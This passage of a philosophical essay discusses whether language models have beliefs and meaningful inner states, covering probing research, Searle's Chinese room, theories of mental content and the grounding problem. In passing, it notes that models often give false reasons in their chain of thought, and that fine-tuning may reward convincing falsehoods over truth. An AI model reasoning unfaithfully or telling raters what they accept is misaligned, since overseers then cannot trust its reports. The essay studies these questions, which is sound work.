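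Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 search for a "truth direction" is a good test case. They found directions in the activations that separate true from false statements of various types, such as those about where cities are, so the representation does fairly well on accuracy. When they replaced activations that seemed to encode truth with ones that seemed to encode falsehood, the model tended to call true statements false, and the opposite swap tended to make it call false statements true. This is evidence that the model uses the representation, but only in a task where it had to say whether a statement was true. The umbrella test requires more, since a person's belief about umbrellas affects what they do even when nobody asks about it.

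The results were worse for coherence and uniformity. The direction for positive statements about cities sometimes differed from the direction for negative ones. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered is that models represent the truth of different types of statement without a single representation of truth. They also found that, for more complicated sentences, probes worked better at later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this need not count against uniformity, because a model may have to judge "A" and "B" separately before it can judge "A and B". A better method might choose which layer to probe for each kind of sentence.

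A model could also fail the uniformity condition and still have beliefs in some sense. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because researchers want a marker that they can read on new topics, including those where they don't know the answer. A model that tracked truth differently on different topics would have beliefs that are harder to find. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that people store beliefs in separate fragments, a single probe might not work on humans either.

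These conditions concern what a model represents at one moment. Fodor's theory is about beliefs that stay stored until they are needed, whereas a model's activations represent the drawer only temporarily. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's representations must be over time to count as beliefs.

### From representations to thought logs

Work from 2025 and 2026 provides stronger evidence that language models represent the world than that they have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, who found the evidence about models' goals inconclusive, judged in 2026 that the evidence that models represent the world is quite strong. The experiments on truth directions described above used models from 2023 or earlier, which were much less capable than current ones, so the results don't show whether a current model has a single representation of truth.

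In his 2025 paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers calls for methods that identify both a proposition and the system's attitude to it, which requires more than a marker of truth. Researchers can often tell that a concept such as *war* is active in a network, but the concept is active whether the system believes that there is a war, fears one or is trying to start one. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* describes his main goal as "thought logging", or keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. The log of a chess program might show that its goal is to win, that it gives a credence of 0.8 to the proposition that moving its queen to f8 will win, and that it therefore adopts the goal of making that move. A fuller log would add the system's reasons and the mechanisms that produced each attitude. No log could be complete, because a system may have infinitely many attitudes,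 but it could cover those active at a given moment.

Chalmers calls the attitudes in a thought log generalized propositional attitudes. They include any states that function as beliefs and desires, whether or not those states are conscious. Unlike a list of quasi-beliefs, a thought log must accurately describe what happens inside the system.

According to The Decoder, Chalmers examined four existing methods and found that each supplies only part of what a log needs:

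| Method | What it can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Finds the parts of a network that matter for a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and can help researchers change the fact to Rome | Fragile, depends on the wording of the prompt and handles one fact at a time |
| Probes | Read off propositions that researchers choose in advance, including some that link a person to a country | Hard to generalise |
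| Sparse autoencoders | Break activations down into features, more than 34 million of them in a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet | Mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions |
| Chain of thought | Shows the intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers | Models often give false reasons for their answers |

Causal tracing and probes are also mostly limited to states that resemble beliefs. This is a serious gap, because a probe that reads only the location of the pills can't distinguish a model whose goal is to help the nurse from one whose goal is to write what a helpful assistant would write. A good thought log would show which goal the model was acting on.

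## Searle's Chinese room

A thought log like the one Chalmers wants would record a system's beliefs and desires, which requires the system's inner states to be about something. John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough to give a system such states. His first target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs in the 1970s that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people can infer that he didn't because they know how restaurants work. Schank's programs used a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants to give the same sort of answer. Enthusiasts concluded that the computer understood the story.

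### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines running a computer program by hand while locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by shape alone and for handing certain characters back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program". In time, the rules and his skill at following them improve until his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English. He answers these questions equally well, but he understands only the English stories.

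The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program, and he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running the program. He argues that no other program is enough for understanding either, however it works, since a person could follow its instructions without understanding what the symbols mean. His argument is more ambitious than Block's, which relied on one peculiar machine, the lookup table.

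Searle calls his target "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He does not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. He accepts that a machine could think, because he regards human beings as biological machines. He also grants that a digital computer can think, in the sense that a brain fits some description of a computer. He denies that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program.

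Some critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agrees, and says he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thinks the computer's understanding is zero, like that of a car or an adding machine.

### The argument in premises

A decade later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the reasoning more formally:

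1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore, programs alone neither constitute minds nor guarantee them.

Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics concerns what they mean. A typical instruction in a simple program is to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The instruction works whatever the digits stand for and whatever the computer is made of. The second premise is that thoughts are about things, such as elections.

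The story of the room supports the third premise, because the man has all the syntax but none of the meaning. Searle also calls this premise a logical truth, but a logical truth would hardly need a story to support it. It does seem to be a logical truth that having a syntax and having a meaning are different properties, but it is less obvious that nothing could come to have meaning *by* manipulating symbols in the right way. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, object that classical AI was a bet that something could, so Searle cannot simply assume that nothing could.

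Searle also argues that symbols can mean anything. If the man gets bored, he might decide that the Chinese characters stand for chess moves, and somebody at the window might read them as stock-market predictions. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, replied that reading a long Chinese conversation as stock-market predictions would take a description about as long as the conversation. Dennett borrowed this point about decoding from McCarthy. But even if only one interpretation of a text makes sense, it does not follow that the text means anything to the system that produces it.

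The first premise has a weakness too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a parody by Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This confuses a recipe with carrying it out. A program likewise does nothing until it is run, and running it is a physical process in which some states cause others.

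Searle answers that, according to strong AI, a computer's physical powers are irrelevant, since the same program could run on silicon chips or on beer cans powered by windmills. He says the only power symbols have as symbols is to produce the next step of the program. A functionalist can reply that all these machines share a pattern of causes and effects, and that having a mind consists in having such a pattern. Searle's premises don't settle whether such a pattern could be enough for meaning, so his argument depends largely on whether the Chinese room story shows that it isn't.

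### Could something other than the man understand?

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also finds it hard to see how combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could produce something that does.

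Jack Copeland questions the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no system inside him does. Part of a cricketer's brain may solve equations that help the cricketer catch a ball, though the cricketer couldn't solve them. Similarly, something in the man's head might understand Chinese even though he does not.

According to the virtual-mind reply, which develops this idea, running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system, as a character in a video game is distinct from the console. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Cole's argument for this reply, which considers what happens when people ask the room personal questions. If they ask in Chinese how tall it is, or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle. The program might also answer questions in Korean, expressing different memories and opinions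 and denying that it knows any Chinese. If anybody understands the Chinese questions, it is not Searle, and his ignorance is no evidence that nobody does.

Searle considered an early version of this reply, in which the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also thought that the only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that it would pass Turing's test, when the dispute is about whether passing is enough for understanding. By the same reasoning, he said, one might conclude that his stomach understands, because under some description it processes information.

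Searle's stomach objection is weak against functionalists, who require far more organisation than a stomach has. But he is right that the virtual-mind reply gives no positive reason to think anything in the room understands. His own conclusion that nothing in the room understands also needs support. When he says what the Chinese subsystem knows, he describes what the *man* knows about the symbols, and his opponents already accept that the man doesn't understand them.

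### Robots, simulated brains and other people

Schank's colleagues at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs. Such a robot might learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle notes that they concede that understanding is more than manipulating symbols, since they add causal connections with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand any of the symbols.

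Fodor accepted that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but thought that Searle had dismissed the robot too quickly. A connection to the world that runs through a man following rules may be the wrong kind, but other kinds might still work. If the robot destroyed Tokyo while Searle followed his notebooks, Searle would not be committing the crime, and his ignorance of what the robot is doing tells us little about what the robot knows. Conceding that a program is not enough also does no harm to a functionalist like Lewis, whose definition of Anna's belief about the rain already mentioned things in the world, such as clouds and umbrellas.

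Other critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. According to Searle, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce understanding. This example relies on our intuition that plumbing is not the kind of thing that understands, whereas the original story relies on what a man knows about his own grasp of Chinese.

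Zenon Pylyshyn tested that sense in 1980 with an early version of the thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons. Pylyshyn said that, on Searle's view, the person would keep speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this result, but he would have to explain when the meaning disappears and why the person never notices.

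The other-minds reply, which is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson, holds that if we credit other people with understanding Chinese because of how they behave, we should credit a computer on the same basis. Searle answers that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that if a program can run without understanding, understanding must be more than running a program. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind, but only until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

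This is a good answer to anyone who infers what understanding *is* from how we detect it. It still leaves a practical problem about visitors from another planet, who might talk as well as we do but share none of our biology. Critics also ask how evolution could have favoured real understanding if mere symbol processing could produce the same behaviour, since natural selection works on behaviour. Searle can reply that natural selection produced hearts made of muscle, although a mechanical pump might have moved blood just as well. Understanding could likewise be the way our ancestors' brains produced useful behaviour, even if other ways are possible.

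### Slow rooms and dark rooms

Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", and many critics think it misleads people about speed and scale. Churchland and Churchland compare it with a man waving a magnet in a dark room. James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the waves are far too long and weak for our eyes to detect. A sceptic who saw only the dark room might have concluded that Maxwell was wrong. We may likewise fail to recognise understanding in an extremely slow system.

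Churchland and Churchland make a similar point about the size of Searle's "Chinese gym", an imagined hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in a neural network. They calculate that a brain-sized network of this kind would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. None of those people would need to understand Chinese, just as no neuron understands English.

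Searle rejects the comparison with light because physicists can explain how electromagnetic waves produce their effects, whereas symbols have no physical powers of their own. This again raises the question of whether a running program is more than symbols. But the magnet example shows only that our failure to notice something can mislead us, not that there is anything in the Chinese room to notice.

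Critics also disagree about whether the room's slowness matters. Dennett argues that a creature that thinks too slowly to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin replies that a slow system could still think and be conscious. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would still believe that we understand our own languages.

Cole reverses the intuition by imagining that each of your neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons might find it absurd that the chemicals they release add up to somebody who understands English, but they would be wrong. The example weakens Searle's step from what the man understands to what the whole system understands. It doesn't challenge his claim that the man understands no Chinese, which is hard to doubt.

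### Brains, storms and causal powers

Searle's view, which philosophers call biological naturalism, is that brains cause minds through their specific biological powers. He gives the example of thirst. At least some kinds of thirst are caused by certain neurons in the hypothalamus firing in response to angiotensin II. If brains cause minds, anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to theirs. Similarly, an electric engine must produce as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, however it works. Since a program is not enough for a mind, an artificial brain could not have the necessary powers just by running one.

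Searle does not conclude that only living things can think. He says that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and that for all we know somebody could build a thinking machine from silicon chips. Such a machine would think because of what the chips can do physically, not just because it ran the right program.

Searle supports this view by distinguishing simulation from duplication. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make anything wet, or a simulation of digestion to digest a pizza. He argues that there is likewise no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

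Copying the organisation of some things does produce the real thing, which is a problem for the storm comparison. An artificial heart pumps real blood, and Searle himself says that his adding machine can calculate, although it doesn't know what the numbers mean. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is also an instance of it if being that thing depends only on functional organisation. Being a storm also depends on water, but functionalists think that having a mind is more like calculating. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to consciousness and concludes that the storm comparison assumes which level of description matters, and so cannot establish it. The comparison does refute the view that every perfect simulation is a duplicate, but functionalists don't have to hold that view.

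Searle also never says which of the brain's powers a thinking machine would need. Churchland and Churchland point out that brains can also smell bad when they rot and harbour slow viruses, and that an artificial mind no more needs these powers than an aircraft needs to lay eggs. They describe chips built by Carver Mead and his colleagues that respond to real light with output very like a retina's, without using any of the brain's chemicals. Such a chip does a retina's work, although it doesn't see anything because it has no brain to send its output to.

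If the relevant power is simply the power to produce understanding, Searle's conclusion is true but doesn't help us judge a new machine, because we would have to know whether the machine understands before we could say whether it has the power. Searle might reply that neuroscience will one day identify the mechanism. That is a reasonable hope, but until then his view rules out a program as enough for understanding without specifying what would be enough.

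### Networks without a rulebook

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the scenario as science fiction because no program came close to passing Turing's test. Language models have made this objection obsolete, but they work differently from Schank's programs. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) explains that older symbolic systems use stored rules, whereas a neural network's weights determine how it processes its input. The network's behaviour may conform to a rule that isn't written down anywhere inside it.

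Churchland and Churchland therefore thought that Searle's argument, even if sound, would not apply to neural networks. Searle replied that a computer that works one step at a time can do any computation that a parallel network can do, and so can a man with enough paper. To run a language model, the man would need its weights and instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, but he would not need to understand any of the conversation. If the model used 100 billion weights for each token and he did one multiplication a second, a single token would take him more than 3,000 years.

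Copeland objects that Searle forgets his own distinction between simulation and duplication. Even if a man who simulates a network understands nothing, the network he simulates might still understand. This is a good objection if the network is a brain, or a machine whose physical parts work like neurons. It is weaker for a language model on an ordinary digital computer, because the man could run the same program as the computer.

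The lack of a rulebook makes the room a misleading picture of what happens inside the system, but it does not by itself defeat Searle's argument. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people could ask the room in Chinese to add any two numbers. No finite list of answers could cover every sum, so the rules must include a method for adding. Searle could accept this, since he already allows that machines calculate without understanding.

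Training makes a bigger difference to his claim that any meaning in a computer exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. Schank's team put what they knew about restaurants into their program. Nobody put a map of the board into the Othello network, but it developed one in training and used it to choose moves. If the man ran that network by hand, his worksheets would contain the same map, though he wouldn't know it. Searle would presumably say it is a map only to the researchers who read it. But the map guides the moves whether or not anybody reads it. Whether that is enough to make it *about* a board depends on what gives inner states their meaning.

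Emily Bender has proposed a thought experiment better suited than Searle's to systems that learn from text. As *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes it, a person who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, is locked in a library full of Thai books and has nothing to connect the words to. Unlike the person in Searle's room, this person has no rulebook. The example is about whether anyone could *learn* meanings from text alone, which is the problem of grounding, whereas Searle's argument concerns any program, however it came about.

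### A room with cameras and arms

The machine described in the robot reply now exists, at least in outline. *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) presents a single model that handles images, video, language and robot action. One part plans a task and predicts what the robot will see, and another turns the plan into movements. Such a model could in principle control Schwitzgebel's ward robot.

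According to *Physical AI* (2026), training on images, text and video gives a robot useful knowledge but does not teach it the reach of its own arm or the limits of its motors. Reliable control also requires feedback from the robot's own actions.

Searle's answer applies to these machines exactly as it did to the imaginary robot. The camera's output would reach the man as more numbers, and he would not know that they had anything to do with a drawer, however good the camera or strong the arm. Fodor's objection, that the man's ignorance shows nothing about the robot, also still applies. A body does add a causal connection between the word "drawer" and a drawer, but whether that is enough for meaning depends on the theory of meaning.

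### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Searle died in 2025, and philosophers and scientists still disagree about his argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided on whether language models understand what they read and write, and treats the Chinese room as the classic argument that they do not. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) uses a new thought experiment to argue that language models do not understand, because an unavoidable ambiguity stops them from tying their words to definite concepts. This argument resembles Searle's point about chess and the stock market, so Nissani also needs to answer McCarthy.

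Much of the recent debate concerns consciousness rather than understanding. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports growing support for a form of biological naturalism that is stricter than Searle's own position, on which only the right kind of biological system can be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stays closer to Searle, defending the distinction between simulating a mind and having one and stressing that he never ruled out conscious machines. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) repeats the storm comparison and adds that a simulated kidney does not filter blood.

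Functionalists have become more careful in their claims. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees that neither a film of a brain nor a lookup table merely labelled as a mind is conscious. But it denies that these cases rule out consciousness in a machine that physically has the same causal organisation as a conscious brain. A related paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), discusses photosynthesis, another of Searle's comparisons. Simulated photosynthesis makes no glucose because the computer lacks the chemical organisation of a plant cell. Whether minds depend on chemistry in this way is still an open question, and the paper cites Block's view that introspection alone cannot answer it.

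Some researchers have tried to say which features of brains matter. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) discusses a proposal that the relevant features are processes in which continuous changes and discrete events influence each other. This is more specific than anything Searle offered, but the paper calls the connection between such features and consciousness "somewhat implicit".

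These arguments are relevant to understanding only if understanding requires consciousness. Searle came to think it does, and held that an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support his move from understanding to consciousness. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out a machine that understands Chinese without feeling anything.

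Churchland and Churchland, who are among Searle's sharpest critics, agree with him that passing Turing's test is not sufficient for conscious intelligence, because it matters how a system produces its answers. The man in the room gives replies in Chinese that are as good as his replies in English. An examiner who inferred from the Chinese replies that he understands Chinese would be mistaken, whether or not something else in the room understands it. Passing a conversational test therefore does not by itself establish understanding, though good answers can still be evidence of it.

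## What gives inner states their meaning

A man who runs the Othello network by hand has a map of the board in his worksheets, although he doesn't know it. Whether the map is *about* a board depends on what makes any inner state about anything. Philosophers' answers to this question are called theories of content. Most philosophers who develop them want a naturalistic theory, which explains content through relations that don't themselves involve meaning, such as causes, probabilities and evolutionary history. An explanation of meaning that relied on other meanings would be circular.

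A theory of content must also allow for error, since a nurse can believe that the pills are in the second drawer when they are in the third. Philosophers therefore test their theories on mistakes, and they often use one that frogs seem to make.

### The frog and the pellet

Frogs flick out their tongues at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. If an experimenter tosses a lead pellet past a frog, the pellet triggers the same cells in the frog's visual system as a fly would, and the frog snaps at it. Most people would say the frog has made a mistake, but that is true only if the firing of those cells means something like "fly". If it means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't a fly.

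Fred Dretske's theory starts from information, which smoke carries about fire because the two go together. On his strict definition, carrying the information that *p* means guaranteeing it: whenever the state occurs under certain background conditions, *p* has a probability of 1. This rules out the frog's mistake, because if pellets sometimes make the cells fire, their firing doesn't guarantee a fly. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that Dretske let a learning period fix the content. If only flies made the cells fire while the frog was learning, the firing came to mean "fly", and a pellet that sets it off later causes an error. Critics reply that a pellet would have set the cells off during the learning period too, so even then their firing guaranteed only something small, dark and moving. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of *p*. That makes error possible,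 but the firing also raises the probability that it is summer, which nobody thinks is what the firing means.

A simple causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. Since flies and pellets both make the cells fire, the firing would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would be right either way. Fodor tried to solve this by asking which causal link depends on the other. A painted mule can make somebody think "zebra" only because zebras do. If zebras stopped prompting the thought, painted mules would stop too, but zebras would still prompt it if painted mules didn't. The thought is therefore about zebras, and applying it to a mule is a mistake. In the frog's case, neither link depends on the other. Flies and pellets both set off the cells because they are small, dark and moving, so the firing seems to mean "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog would still be right about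 the pellet.

Structural theories compare representations to maps, whose parts stand in relations that mirror those between the places they represent. Neighbouring cells in a frog's brain respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and this arrangement guides the tongue. When Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes in the 1940s, the frogs struck in the wrong direction, an error that a structural theory explains well. But a map of positions doesn't distinguish a fly from a pellet in the same place. Matching structures are also easy to find, because one can pair up the members of almost any two large sets so that their structures match, much as one can label the states of Putnam's rock to fit a program. Most structuralists therefore also require a causal or historical link between the map and what it represents.

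Ruth Millikan and other selection theorists hold that an inner state's meaning depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because that is why natural selection preserved hearts. Inner states can have functions too, and on this view a state misrepresents when it fails to perform its function. For Millikan, what a state means depends on how the rest of the animal uses it. The cells that fire when a frog sees a pellet guide its tongue, which helped its ancestors only when it brought them food. The firing therefore means something like "food there", and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Karen Neander, whose example is a toad, holds that the cells have the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects, so those are what they represent. On her view the animal makes a mistake if the cells fire at nothing, but not if they fire at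 a pellet. Selection theorists can explain how error is possible, but they disagree about which cases are errors. They also have to accept that an exact copy of a frog that formed by chance this morning would represent nothing, because it has no history.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions of these theories. As evidence that a network's activations carry information about the world, they cite a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used simple probes on Llama-2, a model trained only on text. The probes could recover where places are and when events happened, and they still worked when the researchers varied the prompts.

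A causal theorist also wants these states to affect what the model does. After the words "I ate these", a model gives "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Researchers can edit the activations that seem to mark "these" as plural and check whether "apple" becomes more likely. They have used such methods to find representations of grammatical number and of facts. Newer methods trace chains of inner states. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found that features for a rhyming word became active before the model wrote the line leading up to it. The model also used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

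The evidence for structure includes experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, another model trained only on text. They gave it grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked it to name the direction of the 1. After seeing examples with only northerly and easterly directions, it could answer questions about southerly and westerly ones. It could also learn from examples in which the researchers had rotated the grids so that the direction words no longer had their ordinary meanings. This makes it unlikely that the model was repeating memorised text. Similarly, given the numerical codes for various reds, it could work out the codes for blues.

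This is a good deal of evidence, but meeting one condition from each theory is easier than meeting all the conditions of any one theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss some of the same experiments and conclude that matching structure isn't enough for representation, because such matches are too easy to find. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that some of the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet them to some extent.

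The question about the frog also arises for the nurse's assistant program. Suppose an activation occurs both when the pills are in the second drawer and when the ward's records list them there, so it carries information about both. When the records are wrong, the activation is mistaken if it means "the pills are in the second drawer" but correct if it means "the records list the pills in the second drawer." A selection theorist would choose between these meanings by asking why training preserved the activation.

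### Does predicting text select for tracking the world?

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Since developers first train a model only to predict text, a selection theorist might conclude that its states have the function of tracking only words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means to predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics helps in predicting the next word of a physics textbook. The frog example supports this, because natural selection favoured frogs that left more offspring, and detecting flies was a means to that end. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that mutations are random, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces error, but they don't see why this difference should matter for content.

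*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examined this kind of selection by training a network on random games of Othello, as in the earlier experiment. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so a network doesn't need to represent them to predict the next move. Probes could still read these squares from the activations better than chance, though less accurately than the squares that mattered.

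To explain this, they divided the training signal into three parts:

- **Direct learning** strengthens a feature because it helps to predict the very next token.
- **Pre-caching** strengthens a feature because later predictions can draw on it through self-attention.
- **Circuit sharing** occurs because the network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one point in the game also runs where it is not.

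Direct learning helped build the representation of squares that affected the next move. It had no detectable effect on the representation of the other squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to it.

A selection theorist can accept representations that are useless for the next move. A frog's cells keep their function when the frog isn't hungry, and the network's representation of a square can likewise keep a function it acquired at other points in the game. But the experiment also suggests that training favours representing the board only as far as this helps predict the next move or later ones.

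Later predictions matter for ordinary text too. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and blocked the part of the training signal that came from later words. These models had a loss (a measure of prediction error) of about 3.29, compared with 2.53 for models trained normally. Simple grammar hardly suffered, so the models seem to have needed this signal for something less local than syntax.

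*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which networks learned artificial languages by predicting the next word. Early in training, the networks organised their inner states by hidden factors that different texts shared. With enough capacity and training time, this organisation disappeared, and the states ended up grouped only by which word came next. This need not happen to language models, which in practice encode and use much of the hidden structure of language. But the experiments suggest that a network can lose such structure and still predict well.

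Othello is also an especially favourable case. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that its rules are a kind of grammar, which allows some sequences of moves and forbids others. A full list of moves also determines the colour of every square, whereas pills may not be where a hospital's records list them.

### The octopus and the telegraph cable

The grounding objection rests on the gap between text and the world. Stevan Harnad raised it in 1990 against programs that manipulate symbols by rule. He compared them to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words.

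In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can imitate one of the people. Then the other person invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will not understand the description, because it has never connected any of the words with the things they refer to.

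The octopus story's prediction about what a system trained on text could say now looks wrong, since language models can discuss devices that users have only just invented. But a system might make sensible remarks about a catapult without representing one. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult, though they think it clearly carries information about the catapult. They suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what causes the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. In support, they cite experiments in which Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the outputs so far.

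Another reply is that people often refer to things they have never encountered. Saul Kripke argued that a name can pass from speaker to speaker along a chain that goes back to its bearer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it. If she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. The words in a model's training data also have a history of meaningful use. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model can refer to Peano too, if it is part of the linguistic community that uses his name.

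Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on the inner states that produce the words. They distinguish five senses of "grounding". Four of them connect a representation with sensory representations, other words, what speakers share, or a body of knowledge. These are all links between representations, so they leave open how any representation comes to be about the world. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it represents.

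One thought experiment is meant to show that sensory data is not enough to give inner states their meaning. Brain implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network is trained to predict the recordings. The network would connect the word "drawer" with many sights and movements, but, like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's dealings with the world.

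On one account, an inner state represents something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. The information can arrive through a long chain, which is how most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. For chatbots, the selection comes mainly from fine-tuning. When people reward a model for accurate answers, training preserves the states that help it get the facts right. Whether an answer is correct then depends on the facts, not only on which words usually follow others.

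The weak point in this argument is that raters reward the answers they *think* are accurate. A convincing falsehood can earn the same reward as the truth, whereas a frog gets no food from snapping at a pellet. Training may therefore have selected the states for tracking what raters accept. The argument is stronger when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, for instance when a computer checks a proof. Even then, knowing that a model has the function of giving correct answers doesn't tell us what any particular activation is about. Lederman and Mahowald add that models without this kind of fine-tuning also produce text that seems meaningful.

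In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough by itself in some domains, especially formal ones such as board games. They also think a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

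### Images and action

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor an arm is necessary or sufficient to give a model's inner states meaning. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels. If a language model sends commands to a robot through a separate controller, the robot's movements don't give the model's states new contents.

They take a different view of newer vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these systems on images, language, the robot's own bodily states and records of its actions. Some inner states survive this training because they help the system choose actions that have the right result. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related point that training on general text may give a model implicit knowledge of the world, but further training on records of interaction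 can improve its predictions of what actions will do.

If developers trained a ward robot in this way, reaching into the wrong drawer would count as a failure whatever anyone thought of it. The robot's inner states would have been selected for tracking drawers, much as the frog's cells were selected for tracking food. The robot Searle discussed also had a causal connection with the world, but success and failure had not necessarily shaped its inner states.

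Humans still choose the robot's tasks and decide what counts as success, so a critic may say that any meaning its states have comes from us. Dennett would reply that human states also get their meaning from a design process, natural selection.

### Do the outputs mean anything?

Having inner states with content is different from producing meaningful words. Goldstein and Levinstein note that someone who sounds out French sentences without knowing French has beliefs, but whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them is a separate question. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

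In one example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see what it is and naturally takes her to mean the equipment, yet most people would judge that she said something false. So her intention helps to determine what "bat" means here. The same is true of "boot", which means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain. These intentions need not be conscious plans. On this account, a speaker implicitly intends to communicate a thought if that thought explains what the speaker says.

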